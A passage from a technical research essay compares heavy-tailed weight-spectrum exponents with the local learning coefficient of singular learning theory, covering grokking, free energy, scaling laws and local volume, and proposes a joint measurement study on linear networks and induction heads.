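Grokking seems to reverse the change in rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a transformer's weights became low-rank as it grokked, which agrees with Mehendale and Chopra's results. During grokking, the LLC fell in Cullen and colleagues' networks, and α fell in Prakash and Martin's transformer. So α can fall both when a network adds strong directions and the LLC rises, and when it discards unnecessary directions and the LLC falls. These opposite relationships could cancel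 out in a correlation computed over a whole training run.

Depth also affects both measures. If a balanced network implements the same map with four layers instead of two, each layer's eigenvalues become their square roots, so an α of 3 becomes 5. Furman and Lau found that exact coefficients generally fell with depth in randomly drawn linear networks. Differences in either measure between architectures are therefore weak evidence about what the networks have learned.

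### Two uses of free energy

Both theories use free energy, which combines fit with complexity by averaging over a model's possible weights. They average over different sets of weights and allow different quantities to grow.

In singular learning theory, the network stays the same size while the number of examples n grows. The free energy is then approximately n times the loss plus the learning coefficient times log n. For example, linear networks with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and either 4 or 5 hidden units have learning coefficients of 32 and 37.5, so the fifth unit adds 5.5 log n to the second term. If the inputs and the noise have unit variance, learning a direction with singular value s lowers the loss by s²/2 per example. The fifth unit therefore lowers the free energy only if s is above about 0.28 for 1,000 examples, or 0.036 for 100,000. With more data, it becomes worthwhile to learn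 weaker directions, which also extends the spectrum downwards.

Wilson and colleagues object that modern deep learning can no longer validly assume a fixed network while the data grow. Their own free energy averages over only the final layer's weights, and they study its limit as that layer's input and output widths grow in proportion.

A simple volume calculation shows why the spectrum matters in one limit and not in the other. Suppose the loss is quadratic in p independent directions with steepness a₁ to a_p. Apart from a constant that depends only on p, the logarithm of the volume with loss below ε is

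(p/2) ln ε − ½ Σ ln a_i.

The first term gives an LLC of p/2. The second depends on the spectrum of steepness values. For 100 directions with a largest steepness of 10, lowering the tail exponent α from 4 to 2 changes the second term by 121. The first term is −461 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and −921 at ε = 10⁻⁸, so the spectrum matters less as the tolerance shrinks. If the tolerance stays fixed and the number of directions grows, both terms grow and the spectrum remains important. The LLC excludes the second term by definition, but the weight-only free energy consists largely of a term of this kind.

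The two limits also give different predictions for test error. In the singular theory, the expected error of a Bayesian learner above the unavoidable noise is approximately the learning coefficient divided by n, so ten times as much data always cuts it to a tenth. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime*, let the data and the network grow together. They study two-layer networks that square their hidden units, trained with weight decay on a target whose own spectrum is a power law. In terms of the target's α, and before the network starts to fit noise, their result is that the error falls as

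(n/d)^(−(3 − α)/2),

where d is the number of inputs. With α = 2, ten times as much data cuts the error to about 32%. With α = 1.5, it cuts it to about 18%.

Defilippis and colleagues present this as a first-principles explanation of the link between heavy tails and generalization. The link is real, but the exponent here is a property of the task. A target with a smaller α concentrates its strength in fewer directions and is easier to learn, but lowering α on a given task wouldn't necessarily help. The theory also describes the best-fitting weights rather than how weights change during training, and it uses some equations beyond their proven range, although simulations agree closely.

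The free energies based on weights alone imply different ideal spectra. Martin's assumes many samples and large layers. At each checkpoint, he rescales the spectrum to an average eigenvalue of 1, and he argues that the best layers approach α = 2. Wilson and colleagues' version is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal.

There is also little evidence that free energy predicts when a network will change. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and tested whether the change in free energy predicted the time from memorization to grokking. The relationship was in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second toy model, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

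### The missing joint measurement

No published study appears to compute α and the LLC on the same checkpoints. Results from separate experiments suggest that they won't have one fixed relationship:

| Comparison | α | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches or a higher learning rate | Falls | Falls |
| Early training of a language model | Falls | Rises |
| Grokking modular addition | Falls | Falls |

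The first row combines Martin and Mahoney's and Liu's results for α with an experiment by Lau and colleagues, who trained the image classifier ResNet18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy. In every row, the α and LLC experiments used different networks, so the table is a set of predictions to test in a joint study, not evidence that the two measures agree.

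Such a study could start with linear networks, where researchers can vary rank and decay separately. With 1,000 units per layer, they could set up balanced solutions of rank 100 and rank 200, each with α at 2 and at 4. The exact LLC is 398,750 at rank 100 and 420,000 at rank 200, regardless of α. At either rank, any difference between the LLC estimates for the two values of α would show how strongly the sampler responds to decay.

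The next step would be to measure both in a transformer that forms induction heads. For each head, researchers could track the refined LLC and the α of W_QK, the product of its query and key matrices. After subtracting the trend that a layer's heads share, they might see three informative patterns:

| α | Refined LLC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Shifts | The head has changed both its spectrum and its effect on the loss |
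| Flat | Shifts | The head's directions have changed, or new ones have kept the tail's shape |
| Shifts | Flat | Existing directions have changed strength without altering the local geometry much |

The first pattern would support both measures if it appeared in the induction heads when they formed, and disappeared when the training data suppressed induction. Agreement would be stronger evidence than either result alone, because a bad choice of cutoff and a badly tuned sampler are unlikely to produce errors at the same point in training. A sudden change in the learning rate could still change both measures, so the runs would need the same learning-rate schedule.

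The second pattern is plausible because Borodin and colleagues saw models learn mathematics while their singular values hardly changed. The third pattern would suggest that α changed because of the optimizer rather than a new mechanism.

A third measure, local volume, would also be worth recording on the same checkpoints. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume of nearby weights that give almost the same outputs. For a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of landing in that region at random is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The LLC measures the rate at which a volume shrinks, while local volume also includes the constant that depends on steepness, so it could respond to both the number of learned directions and their strengths. Estimating it takes only a few samples,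 but the simplest version of the estimator is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and the corrected version can still be too low.

All of these measures should be compared against effective rank as a baseline, because rank alone determines the coefficient in the linear network when the layer sizes are fixed.
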